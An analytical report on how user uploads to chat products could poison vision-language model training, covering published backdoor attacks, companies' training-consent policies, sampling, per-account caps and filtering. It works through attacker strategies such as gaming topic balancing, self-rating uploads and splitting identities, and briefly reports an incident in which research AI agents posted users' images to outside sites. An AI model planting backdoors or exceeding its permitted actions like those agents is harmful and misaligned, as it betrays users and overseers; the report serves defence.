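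The count also refers to examples that reach training, and uploaders don't control which ones do. If a developer picked one eligible upload in a hundred at random, an attacker who wanted 250 examples in the training set would have to submit about 25,000. Fifty accounts sending 20 images a day could do this in 25 days. On average, each account would have only five examples in the training set, so a cap of ten per account would rarely take effect. If the pool of uploads doubled while the training set stayed the same size, the attacker would need about 50,000 submissions. A larger pool can therefore offer some protection even if a larger training set doesn't.

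### Newer attacks

Research in 2026 extended these attacks to more behaviours. *ProjLens* (2026) examined four backdoors in LLaVA-1.5, training only the connecting layer and using one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The backdoors succeeded 82% to 98% of the time. But when Tao and colleagues restricted training to the connecting layer, the success rate of their stronger text fell from 83.5% to 22.3%. Training fewer parts of the model may therefore stop one attack but not another. In the same paper, *ProjLens* also tested a small coloured patch and a small area of noise, both meant to make the model refuse to answer, which worked in only 1.5% and 7.65% of cases.

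*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose output the attacker can choose after training. In each poisoned example, a small second picture covers one corner of the image, and the caption describes that picture instead of the main one. The model learns to describe whatever picture is in the corner, so an attacker can later insert a new one and get a description that never appeared in the poisoned data. A test for a few known false answers could therefore miss this backdoor.

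Poisoning can also expose other people's data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker picked 100 targets from 200,000 training samples and crafted 100 poisoned samples for each. The attacker's success rate at extracting the targets from three vision-language models rose from 1–7% to 98%, while the models' normal accuracy stayed the same. However, the attack used 10,000 poisoned samples, far more than the other attacks described here, and an uploader would have to get all of them past selection.

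All three attacks require control over complete training examples. Two others come closer to an uploader's position because they change only the pixels.

The first is *CBV*, in which the attacker keeps each image's original, correct text. The aim was to make a model say "dog" when a triggered image showed people. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time on image captioning across four models. Older methods that changed only the image succeeded about 7% to 15% of the time. At 2% poison, which would be roughly 3,200 images in a set the size of LLaVA-Instruct, *CBV* still succeeded about 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

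*CBV* doesn't require access to the victim model, which makes it more realistic for commercial products than Shadowcast's strongest version. But its attacker publishes a finished dataset with the correct text already in place, whereas an uploader would have to rely on a chat model to describe the altered image correctly. *CBV* classes Shadowcast as an attack that changes the text, while Xu and colleagues call it clean-label. They disagree about definitions, because Shadowcast's captions match their pictures but the attacker writes them.

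In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) applied the idea to preference training, which uses votes. They altered the images but left accurate text and preferences in place. With about 250 poisoned pairs added to 12,283 clean ones, a small version of Qwen3-VL called red traffic lights green in 98% of tests. Making it call red cars blue was harder, with a 66.5% success rate at 5% poison. Achieving these rates required access to the model's weights. When the same images were used on three other models, success rates were 12 to 59 percentage points higher than with unaltered versions of the same pairs.

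Jian and Yang also tried images made by Shadowcast's method, which succeeded only 2% to 13% of the time. They used a different model and a different kind of training from Xu and colleagues, so either difference could explain the lower success rate. In both cases the attacker benefits from knowing details that an uploader to a commercial product usually doesn't know.

Even in Jian and Yang's attack, the attacker supplies more than the image. Each poisoned pair includes a preferred reply that describes the picture correctly and a rejected reply taken from a different picture. In an arena, a suitable pair would appear only if one model happened to make the required mistake and the other did not.

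### No test with uploads alone

None of these studies poisoned a vision-language model through uploads alone, which reflects how researchers usually define the problem. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes data poisoning as an attack by someone with access to the training set. An uploader can only submit material through a form, and that material may eventually be added to the training set.

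The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on an open model. Researchers could submit altered images with ordinary questions, record the model's replies, and mix these conversations into a much larger pool of clean ones. They could then sample and filter the pool as a developer would. After training one copy of the model on the logged replies and another on regenerated replies, they could test both for the planted behaviour. The comparison would show whether regeneration blocks an attack like Shadowcast or supplies the caption the uploader couldn't write.

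## Deciding which uploads may be used: opt-in and opt-out policies

A developer has to exclude the uploads it isn't allowed to train on before it samples or filters anything. An opt-out policy lets it use a conversation unless the user refuses, while an opt-in policy requires the user's agreement first. Chat companies mostly apply opt-out to individuals and opt-in to businesses. Both policies are meant to protect the people who upload, and neither keeps out an attacker who agrees to training. Opt-outs can even help the attacker slightly, because they remove honest uploads and so increase the poisoned share of the data.

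### What the companies allow themselves

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which King, Klyman and colleagues presented at a 2025 AI ethics conference, is the most careful comparison of these policies. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, chosen because they all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. It does not cover xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links to other policies and help pages, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect what it showed new users. They gathered 28 documents in total and labelled the relevant passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. A second team member checked each person's labels.

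King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training. For that company, the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, and their summary table lists it as "not specified". Anthropic still asked for permission in May 2025 but began training on chats by default that September. The general finding seems to have held up since. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

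The companies usually write that they "may" use chats, and King and colleagues take this to mean that a company does use them unless it rules that out. This reading is sensible for anyone worried about privacy, but someone auditing a training set can conclude only that an upload is eligible, since a developer can hold millions of eligible conversations and select very few.

The table below uses newer pages where they exist. Google's wording comes from a copy of its Gemini privacy notice on ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents. Google (2026) last updated the accompanying help pages on 26 October. The entries for Meta and Microsoft come from King and colleagues' study, and the policies may have changed since.

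| Company | Individuals | Business and API customers | Images and files | How to refuse | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used unless the user opts out | Not used by default | Names both | ChatGPT's data controls or the privacy portal; temporary chats | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Used if the training setting is on | Not used by default | Covers "any content" in the conversation | Privacy settings; incognito chats | Undated help pages; terms from 2025 |
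| Google | Used while the Keep Activity setting is on | Typically excluded | Names files and photos | Turn off Keep Activity | October 2026 |
| Meta | Used by default | Typically excluded | Names photos that people post on its products | No clear route | May 2025 |
| Microsoft | Used by default | Typically excluded | Uses images after blurring faces; excludes the contents of files | Offers an opt-out | May 2025 |

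King and colleagues found that business customers' data is typically excluded from training, but this is a general finding, and individual contracts may differ. A developer who relies on one of these companies would need to read its contract to confirm the exclusion.

King and colleagues are inconsistent about which companies train on uploaded images. They write that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all may, but their table lists Meta as doing so, Google as not doing so, and OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies as unspecified. The companies' own statements are a better guide. OpenAI lists images and files among the content it may use, and Google's notice mentions photos. King and colleagues also quote Microsoft's promise to remove metadata and blur faces, which would make little sense if Microsoft never trained on images.

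Sources differ on whether Anthropic's policy is opt-in or opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes giving users a choice, which new users make at sign-up and existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using the product. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) classes the same change as a move to opt-out, because Anthropic may train on conversations unless the user disables the setting. Anthropic asks every user to choose rather than leaving the setting in a menu, but someone who clicks through without reading ends up sharing their conversations, so an auditor should treat these conversations as opt-out data.

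Opting out usually doesn't apply to earlier conversations. When a ChatGPT user opts out, OpenAI stops using new conversations but doesn't promise on its help page to stop using old ones. Anthropic's 2025 terms apply to new or resumed chats, so adding one question to an old conversation could make the photographs earlier in it eligible too. A pipeline therefore needs to store the user's setting and the date with each conversation, because a single yes-or-no field on the account cannot show which rule applied to an older photograph. It also needs to check the current setting again when it selects the data.

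Arenas don't fit the table well because the site's operator may pass uploads on to other companies, and an uploader's privacy settings at OpenAI or Google don't apply there. A developer who receives arena data has no agreement with the uploaders, so it should ask the operator for the terms that applied on the day of each upload.

### Ratings that override a refusal

The feedback button is the exception most likely to surprise people. At OpenAI, using it overrides an opt-out, as in the electricity-bill example. Google's notice makes a similar exception when people who have turned Keep Activity off send feedback. These rules aren't always easy to find. OpenAI left the exception out of a version of its policy page dated 13 March 2026 but included it in a help-centre copy from June. Someone who read only the March version would reasonably have believed that opting out covered everything.

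Anthropic does not train on business conversations by default, but it may do so when a user submits feedback. An employee who presses thumbs-down because the model misread a contract could therefore make that contract eligible for training, regardless of what the employer intended. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn off the feedback button for their whole organisation.

Anthropic also makes an exception for conversations that its systems flag for safety review. It may use consumers' flagged conversations to train models that detect misuse, even if the user didn't allow training. This makes sense because people who misuse a product would otherwise opt out. Hostile uploads are unusually common in flagged conversations, so labelers can't assume that most examples are honest.

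A developer should record whether each conversation was eligible because of the account setting, a rating, or a safety flag. Without that record, the developer can't later honour a narrower promise, such as using rated conversations to evaluate a model but not to train it. The record also helps defend against data poisoning. Attackers don't need the feedback exception, because they can leave training switched on. But if the developer favours rated conversations, attackers can rate their own to make their uploads more likely to be selected.

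### Rewards for sharing business data

OpenAI rewards some API customers for sharing their data. Eligible organisations get up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and ten million on its smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts in the lower usage tiers. Customers can also share evaluations in exchange for up to seven free runs a week, and share the data from a type of fine-tuning in exchange for cheaper use of the resulting model. Sharing is off by default, and only an owner of the organisation can turn it on. By sharing data, the organisation confirms that it has permission to do so.

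That confirmation has to cover people other than the one who gives it. Suppose a small company runs a homework app that sends pupils' photographs to OpenAI's models. The owner accepts the free tokens, but the pupils took the photographs. OpenAI has no direct way to know whether the company asked them, so it must rely on the owner's word.

Free tokens also make it cheaper to send many uploads. If an image, a question and an answer together used 1,000 tokens, a daily allowance of ten million tokens would cover 10,000 submissions from a single organisation. A per-account cap would solve most of this problem, provided the developer applies it to the whole organisation rather than to each user.

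Shared fine-tuning data deserves stricter treatment than ordinary traffic because it consists of finished training examples, and the customer has usually written or chosen the replies. Attackers have the same control in most of the laboratory studies. OpenAI says only that shared data will help it identify usage patterns, measure quality and "inform future evaluation and training", so it may never train on these examples unmodified. A developer that did so would need to vet them like a dataset from an unknown publisher.

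Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a voluntary scheme that covers only sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, through Anthropic's API. An administrator with authority to sign agreements must enrol the organisation, and all its members learn that it has joined. In June 2025 Anthropic was offering participants a 30% discount, but the current description doesn't mention one.

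### Why permission is not vetting

Permission to train on an upload shows that the person in charge of the account doesn't object, but developers have to vet the upload to learn whether it is sound. A group of friends who want a model to call tomatoes "moonfruit" would tick every consent box, because they want their uploads in the training data. People who refuse are more likely to be ordinary users who read the settings or have something private to protect.

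Suppose a developer receives a million uploads, of which 500 are poisoned, and picks 20,000 of the eligible ones at random for training. The attacker always agrees to let their uploads be used, so all 500 poisoned uploads are eligible.

| Policy and response | Eligible clean uploads | Eligible poisoned uploads | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples expected in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody refuses | 999,500 | 500 | 0.05% | 10 |
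| Opt-out removes 10% of clean uploads | 899,550 | 500 | 0.056% | 11 |
| Opt-out removes 40% of clean uploads | 599,700 | 500 | 0.083% | 17 |
| Opt-in, with agreement for 5% of clean uploads | 49,975 | 500 | 0.99% | 198 |
| Same opt-in, and vetting removes 95% of poison | 49,975 | 25 | 0.05% | 10 |

Opt-out probably has a small effect. King and colleagues expect most users to leave the default alone unless a company clearly prompts them, which would put a typical product nearer the second row than the third. Opt-in has a much larger effect, and it helps the attacker. If users can agree with a single click, the attacker's expected count rises from 10 to 198, well above the 50 or so examples that were enough for Shadowcast.

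If a fraction *u* of the clean uploads remains eligible, the ratio of poisoned to clean uploads grows by a factor of 1/*u*. To restore the original ratio, vetting has to remove a fraction 1 − *u* of the poisoned uploads, which is 40% of them when 60% of the clean uploads remain and 95% when only 5% remain.

The example assumes the developer wants a fixed-size training set. A developer who trained on every eligible upload would include all 500 poisoned examples under any of the unvetted policies. Refusals would then help the attacker only if the attack depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. The experiments on text models suggest that this share matters less than the number of poisoned examples.

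Averages can also hide what happens to one category of image. People who upload medical letters probably opt out more often than people who upload holiday photos. Suppose the pool contains 2,000 clean medical letters and an attacker adds 50 poisoned ones, or 2.4% of the total. If the owners of 90% of the clean letters opt out, 200 remain and the attacker's share rises to 20%. A developer who then samples medical documents more heavily because the model reads them badly would also sample the attacker's letters more heavily. Counting opt-outs by category before sampling would reveal the problem, but the count should use only broad labels because these users have asked the developer not to use their content.

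### What opt-in can add

Opt-in becomes a security measure when agreeing takes more than a click. OpenAI's API sharing requires a named owner, and Anthropic's partner programme requires someone authorised to sign for the organisation, so the developer has a customer it can question, suspend or sue. An attacker who could otherwise use fifty free accounts would need fifty plausible businesses, which is possible but costs money and leaves records.

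A smaller pool is easier to inspect. At ten seconds per image, one person would need about 2,800 hours to check a million images but only 139 hours to check 50,000. A team of four could check the 50,000 in a working week. They would still miss clean-label poison, but they would have time to notice forty near-identical photographs from one customer.

A contract covers only the party that signed it. The homework company may be honest while one of its pupils uploads altered diagrams, and the company's account would not look suspicious. The developer could ask business contributors to pass on an anonymous code for each end user, so that it can limit how much each user contributes and exclude a bad user's uploads without dropping the whole customer.

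Companies can also lose the benefit of linking data to accounts if they remove the link too early. Anthropic promises not to associate partner data used for training with other customer information, and its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes removing the user ID from consumer chats before using them. As with de-linked feedback, companies have to run account-level checks before removing the ID, unless a small team that doesn't train models keeps the key that matches data to accounts.

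Opt-in data can also be less useful, because the people who volunteer may differ from the people the product serves. A programme limited to businesses, for example, would collect plenty of invoices but few photographs of rashes or homework. A developer might reasonably use vetted opt-in data for the examples that most influence the model, such as those where the contributor supplies the reply, and take only images and questions from ordinary uploads.

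### People in someone else's picture

The account holder controls all these settings, but an upload can include information about other people. A photograph of a school football team may show fifteen children, though only the parent who uploaded it agreed to anything. A screenshot of a group chat contains messages from people who thought they were writing only to friends, and a doctor's letter names the doctor.

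Age rules don't solve this problem, because they depend on the account holder's age. King and colleagues report that in May 2025, Microsoft did not train its chatbot on data from signed-in users under 18, Anthropic did not accept users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. None of these rules would exclude the football photograph, because its uploader is an adult.

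An incident in September 2026 showed how little control anyone has over an image once it is in a dataset. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 cases in which the agents posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI had most of the images removed. According to ICTjournal's *Des agents d'OpenAI publient en ligne des images d'utilisateurs* (2026), OpenAI said that this was not an appropriate use of the data and that the datasets excluded conversations from users who had opted out of training. If so, opting out kept those users' conversations from being exposed in this incident.

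News reports described the owners' consent differently. Mills wrote that they had not opted out, while The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reported that they had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Mills's description is safer under an opt-out policy, because some owners may never have seen the setting.

OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026). The company told reporters that it strips metadata, names and contact details from uploads before training. As a result, it cannot identify the affected users or notify them directly, as Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) reports. Other people pictured in those users' photographs are even harder to reach. People can ask a company to delete their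 data only if they know it has some, and few know which friends have uploaded pictures of them.

The cautious policy is to let an uploader give permission only for themselves. A developer would then leave out images with recognisable people or other people's private details, unless it had a separate reason to believe those people agreed. Blurring faces, as Microsoft promised to do, keeps more data but protects people less, because name badges, school uniforms and the rest of the scene may still identify them.

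Excluding recognisable people would also have blocked one of the Shadowcast attacks, which used altered photographs of Joe Biden, but it would not have stopped the altered images of warning lights. The model would also learn less about pictures of people, including how to answer harmless questions about posture, clothing or what is happening in a crowd. To train it on such questions, a developer could use licensed photographs whose subjects have signed releases.

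### What the law makes developers disclose

From 2026, California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including where the data came from, when they collected it and whether it contains personal information. The law does not list user uploads as a separate category. King and colleagues expected it to do little for transparency because it requires only summaries and is hard to enforce.

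OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* supports their prediction. It covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI lists text, images, audio and audiovisual content, acknowledges that some of its data may include personal information, and mentions that users can opt out. It identifies information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as a source of the data.

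That phrase covers both unvetted uploaders and paid staff. A reader can't tell whether the users supplied images or only text, or how much of the material came from each group. OpenAI had used the same wording for earlier models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers' openness, judged that the wording left it unclear how the company acquired data.

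The European Union's template is more useful here than the California summary. The template includes a direct question about user data, which led OpenAI to list images for GPT-6 Astra. The California summary mentions users and images in different paragraphs and never connects them.

An investigation by Canadian regulators gives a rough sense of how much training data comes from users. According to the report, published by British Columbia's privacy office (OIPC), users' interactions with ChatGPT were one of three sources of personal information for OpenAI's models, and public internet sources made up the vast majority of the training datasets. Uploads may have more influence than a small overall share suggests, because a developer may concentrate them in the much smaller datasets it uses for fine-tuning.

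Neither of OpenAI's summaries gives the number of images that came from users, and King and colleagues found similar gaps in the privacy policies. The companies gave no details of how they store and process chats for training, and did not make clear when, or whether, they separate chats from users' identities. Only Microsoft listed the kinds of personal data it removes from chats before training. Much of what the companies did disclose was scattered across documents, and the researchers had to read six for OpenAI alone. An auditor who needs these answers will have to get the developer's internal records of the permission attached to each example, the reason it was eligible, and the number of examples from each account, counted before the developer removed the account field.

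## Sampling from the pool of uploads

A popular chat product collects far more eligible uploads than its developer needs for fine-tuning, so the developer draws a sample. The sampling rule strongly affects how many of an attacker's images reach training. Suppose a pool holds 100 million uploads, including 10,000 that an attacker submitted, 200 from each of 50 accounts, and the developer wants 100,000 examples.

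### Uniform sampling

Under uniform sampling, every upload has the same chance of selection, here one in a thousand. On average, 10 of the attacker's images enter the training set. The number will usually fall between 4 and 17 and will almost never reach the 50 or so that were enough for Shadowcast. The attacker would have to submit about 50,000 images for an average of 50 to be selected.

Uniform sampling reduces the number of poisoned images, but the ones that get through still work. This can hold even when an attacker designs the images to work together and most of them are dropped. *MetaPoison* (2020), which presents a clean-label attack on image classifiers, describes an experiment in which the researchers designed 5,000 poisoned dog pictures together and used a random 500 of them. The subset worked better than 500 pictures designed as a complete set. An attacker who expects to lose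 most of their uploads can therefore prepare a large set and let the developer sample from it.

Uniform sampling also preserves the natural mix of requests, which is useful if a developer wants the next model to serve existing users. But it selects few examples of rare subjects. If only 2,000 of the 100 million uploads showed knitting patterns, a uniform sample of 100,000 would include about two of them.

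### Balancing by topic

A developer can include more examples of rare topics by sorting the uploads into topics and drawing the same number from each. With 500 topics and 200 images from each, the sample contains 200 knitting patterns instead of two.

Chou and colleagues published a procedure of this kind, though they used it to build a 500-prompt test rather than a training set. They kept only single-turn English conversations and used the CLIP model to convert each image and each prompt into a vector. They averaged the two vectors to get one point per conversation, then ran a clustering program that treats dense groups of points as topics. Finally, they sampled uniformly from each topic.

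Balancing helps an attacker who picks a small topic. Under balancing, an image's chance of selection is 200 divided by the size of its topic. In an average topic of 200,000 images, that is still one in a thousand, but in a topic of 20,000 it is one in a hundred. If the attacker's 10,000 images make up half of a 20,000-image topic, about 100 of them enter the training set, ten times as many as under uniform sampling.

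The attacker may be able to create a topic instead of finding a small one. A clustering program that looks for dense groups could put the attacker's 10,000 similar images in a topic of their own, and all 200 examples drawn from that topic would be the attacker's. A fixed list of topics prevents this. A developer who prefers automatic clustering could draw only from topics with images from a minimum number of accounts, say 1,000.

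A compromise is to draw from each topic in proportion to the square root of its size. If the other 499 topics are equally large, the 20,000-image topic supplies about 63 examples, about 32 of them from the attacker. Rare topics still get more than their share of the pool, but the attacker gains less than under full balancing.

### Preferring hard cases and strong replies

Developers may prefer examples that the current model handles badly, because training it on another thousand photographs that it already describes correctly improves it little. Votes are an easy way to find these examples. In VisionArena's battles, visitors voted that both replies were bad for 31% of homework questions but only 11% of requests for a caption. Chou and colleagues used such votes to find ten images on which most or all of the models they tested failed.

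However, uploaders rate their own uploads. Suppose honest users give a thumbs-down to 2% of their uploads, and the attacker gives one to all 10,000 of theirs, which takes one extra click per image. If the developer draws all 100,000 examples from uploads with a thumbs-down, about 500 will be the attacker's, fifty times as many as under uniform sampling.

A developer could instead select images on which several models disagree, since uploaders can't directly control how much the models disagree. But an altered image that fools one encoder and not another would also cause disagreement, so this method could favour the kind of image used in Shadowcast. Hard cases are still worth including, but the developer should limit their share of the sample and check them more closely than the rest.

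Preferring replies from strong models, as Chou and colleagues did for VisionArena's training set, is meant to improve the answers rather than the mix of subjects. It also makes it harder for an attacker to plant a plainly false answer. But uploaders can often choose the model, at least in direct chats and paid products. If strong models wrote 40% of the replies in the pool and the attacker always used one, a uniform draw from the strong-model conversations would contain about 25 of the attacker's images, compared with 10 in a draw of the same size from the whole pool.

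### Removing duplicates

Duplicates waste training time and give too much weight to whatever people repeat. The best figures come from text. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

Exact matching misses most of this repetition. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed identical WildChat conversations, which shrank the collection by only 1.4%. It then kept the English conversations and dropped any whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the collection. This cut 474,405 conversations to 301,396, a loss of 36%.

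Thousands of pupils might write "solve this and show all your working" under different homework problems, and a rule that compares only the text would discard nearly all of these uploads. A developer should remove an upload only when both the image and the question closely match another example, or when the same image recurs so often that it needs investigating.

If the attacker's 10,000 images are copies of 20 photographs, removing duplicates before balancing leaves 20 images among 10,000 clean ones, and the developer will probably draw none of them. If they are 10,000 different photographs, the step removes nothing. Removing duplicates also helps with the altered diagram that many innocent people save from the same website, because it reduces their copies to one.

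### Capping each account

A per-account cap limits the attacker even when every image is different. If the cap is one image per account, the attacker can add only 50 images to the topic with 50 accounts. If the 10,000 clean images in the topic come from 10,000 different users, the cap removes none of them. The developer then draws 200 images from 10,050, and about one is the attacker's.

The table shows the expected number of the attacker's images among those 200. The attacker submits 10,000 images in every case, split evenly between the accounts.

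| Attacker's accounts | No cap | Cap of ten | Cap of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 500 | 100 | 67 | 10 |
| 3,300 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An attacker with 10,000 accounts can again get 100 images into the sample, because each account stays within the limit. Reaching 50 images under a cap of one image per account takes about 3,300 accounts. The cap therefore means that an attacker needs many accounts rather than just many images, which are nearly free, and its value depends on how hard it is to open thousands of accounts unnoticed.

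These numbers also depend on how many honest users there are. If only 500 people had uploaded the topic's 10,000 clean images, a cap of one image per account would leave 500 clean images and 50 from the attacker, and about 18 of the attacker's images would enter the sample. A developer should count how many different people contribute to each topic before relying on a cap.

The developer also has to apply the cap before drawing the sample. If it draws 200 images first and then keeps one per account, about 43 of the attacker's images remain, because the draw includes at least one image from most of the 50 accounts.

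### Choosing the size of the cap

Most published advice on capping the number of examples per user comes from work on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making artificial data from private records, suggests setting the cap at the median and then adjusting it. It warns that a cap of one can reduce quality, because people who contribute many examples may contribute better ones.

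A low cap underrepresents people who upload a lot. If the cap were one upload per person, a teacher who uploads 300 worksheets would count the same as someone who once photographed a parking ticket. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) calls this distortion truncation bias. Caps can also severely shrink a small dataset. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) took at most one conversation from each participant in PRISM, a public set of conversations, and applied several other rules, which left only 1,384 of 7,125 conversations. A chat company with 100 million uploads can lose far more and still have enough data.

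Some evidence suggests that per-user caps reduce one person's influence on the trained model. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested a method for detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned on a particular user's documents. On a set of news articles, the method scored 77% when each planted user had supplied 100 documents, where 50% is chance. With five documents per user, it did little better than chance. Detecting someone's data is different from poisoning a model, but both depend on that person's examples affecting the model.

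*Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for capping contributions that accepts a separate limit for each user. A developer could allow one image from an account opened last week and ten from a customer who has paid for three years. The attacker would then have to maintain thousands of accounts for years or settle for the lower limit.

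Cohen-Addad and colleagues focused mainly on records that belong to several people, such as a group photograph. In each round of their method, every person proposes as many records as their remaining allowance permits, and the program accepts a record only if everyone it belongs to has proposed it. A developer defending against poisoning can usually count only the uploader, because the uploader chose to submit the picture. Counting everyone in the picture would matter if the developer also wanted to limit how often one face appears in training.

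### Caps without registration

A per-user cap is hard to enforce on sites that don't require registration. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* separated WildChat's users by their hashed IP addresses. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) combined the hashed address with the technical details that a browser sends with each request. This can separate two pupils on the same school network, but it can also count one person as several users when they switch browsers. An attacker could exploit this by producing 10,000 combinations of address and browser instead of the 10,000 accounts in the last row of the table, which would be much easier.

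Chat products that allow signed-out use can have the same problem. Google says that signed-out use of Gemini isn't associated with a Google account. A developer could exclude signed-out uploads from training, or put them in a separate pool that supplies a small, fixed share of the sample. Limiting that pool to 1% of the 100,000 examples would still allow up to 1,000 images, which is enough for several of the published attacks, so the developer would also need to spread those images across topics.

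### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

Drawing more training examples from the same pool doesn't protect against poisoned images, because it brings in proportionally more of them. Under uniform sampling, if a draw of 100,000 examples includes about 10 of the attacker's images, a draw of one million would include about 100.

The developer could instead keep the 100,000 examples and add a million clean ones from a trusted source. This would reduce the share of poisoned images but not their number, and in the experiments on text models described earlier, the number mattered far more.

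*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that extra clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In their one experiment with images, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The trained classifier identified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

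Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean pictures help the classifier link the patch to the label "7". In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so those pictures alone don't show whether the patch or the digit determines the label. The clean pictures show the same digits without the patch and with different labels, which leaves the patch as the explanation. In the team's language-model experiments, the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data alone did not produce it. A topic-balanced sample could supply this contrast, since it would place about 100 clean images from the same topic beside the attacker's 100.

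Clarke and colleagues also found that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, so these results don't mean that a handful of poisoned images becomes dangerous once a developer adds enough clean ones. In a test that taught a language model to write like someone from the nineteenth century, 600 poisoned examples mixed with 20,000 clean ones succeeded 77% of the time. With only 100 poisoned examples in a set of the same total size, success fell to 8%. None of their language-model experiments used images.

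Other research suggests that dilution sometimes works. *Nightshade* (2023) poisoned image generators so that a word such as "dog" produced the wrong picture. The number of poisoned examples needed rose in proportion to the clean data about the same concept, averaging 2% of it. This attack has no trigger, so every clean picture of a dog contradicts it. Clean pictures don't contradict a backdoor in the same way because they lack its trigger, which probably explains much of the difference.

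*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports the most relevant test on a vision-language model, which tried three backdoors on a version of LLaVA. The backdoors succeeded 57% to 100% of the time when 1% of the training data was poisoned, but none of them worked at 0.1%. The test varied only the proportion of poisoned examples, so their number also fell tenfold, and either change could explain the failure.

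For an attack without a trigger, the poisoned share of the topic may matter more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Uniform sampling doesn't lower that share. The attacker's images make up half the topic in the pool, so a uniform draw would contain about 10 of them and 10 clean ones. With 50 accounts, the cap of one reduces them to about one in 200. The cap lowers both the number and the share of poisoned images, so it helps whichever matters more. Until someone repeats these experiments with uploads, limiting the number of poisoned examples is safer than trying to outnumber them.

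### What developers say about sampling

Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* makes the most direct statement about sampling. The announcement, which 9to5Google (2025) covered on 13 August 2025, says that Google will use "a sample of your future uploads" to improve its services when the Keep Activity setting is on. It doesn't explain how Google chooses the sample or give its size, which could be a small fraction of uploads or most of them.

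Google's help page from August 2026 adds that human reviewers see "a subset of chats". It also says that Google uses photos shared while Keep Activity is on to improve its services, but that passage doesn't repeat that only a sample is affected. A cautious user would assume that any such photo could be chosen.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages on training don't explain how the companies pick from the eligible conversations, and neither do their California disclosures. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that OpenAI's summary touches on all 12 categories of information the law requires, but PYMNTS reports that both companies' filings rely on general categories and name no specific datasets.

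Chou and colleagues report that they preferred conversations from strong models for VisionArena, but they don't say how many conversations came from each model, how they chose among those conversations, or whether they limited any user's contribution.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what fraction of uploads they use, or whether they balance topics, favour badly rated replies, or limit how much data comes from any one account. They may well do all three. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker who knew the topic list could target the smallest topic. But a company could disclose that it limits data per account, and at what stage, without revealing the topics. The European Union's template doesn't currently require this, because the European Commission kept it less detailed to protect trade secrets.

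## Filtering uploads automatically

Sampling rules and per-account caps limit how many bad uploads reach the training set, but they don't check what the pictures show. Developers first check the content with programs, most of which look for material they can't lawfully use or don't want, such as child abuse, graphic violence or a stranger's home address. Like VisionArena's checks, these programs would miss a tomato labelled "moonfruit", so finding it takes a filter designed to detect poisoned data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a promising one. The filter caught nearly all the poison in the paper's main tests, but on ordinary uploads it would probably remove hundreds of honest users' images for each poisoned one.

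### Known images of child abuse

The first filter compares each upload with abuse images that investigators have already identified. Developers can't keep a library of such pictures, so they compare hashes, which are short codes computed from an image. An ordinary checksum changes completely if one pixel changes, so services such as PhotoDNA compute codes that stay similar when someone shrinks or recompresses a picture. The filter reports a match when two codes are close enough.

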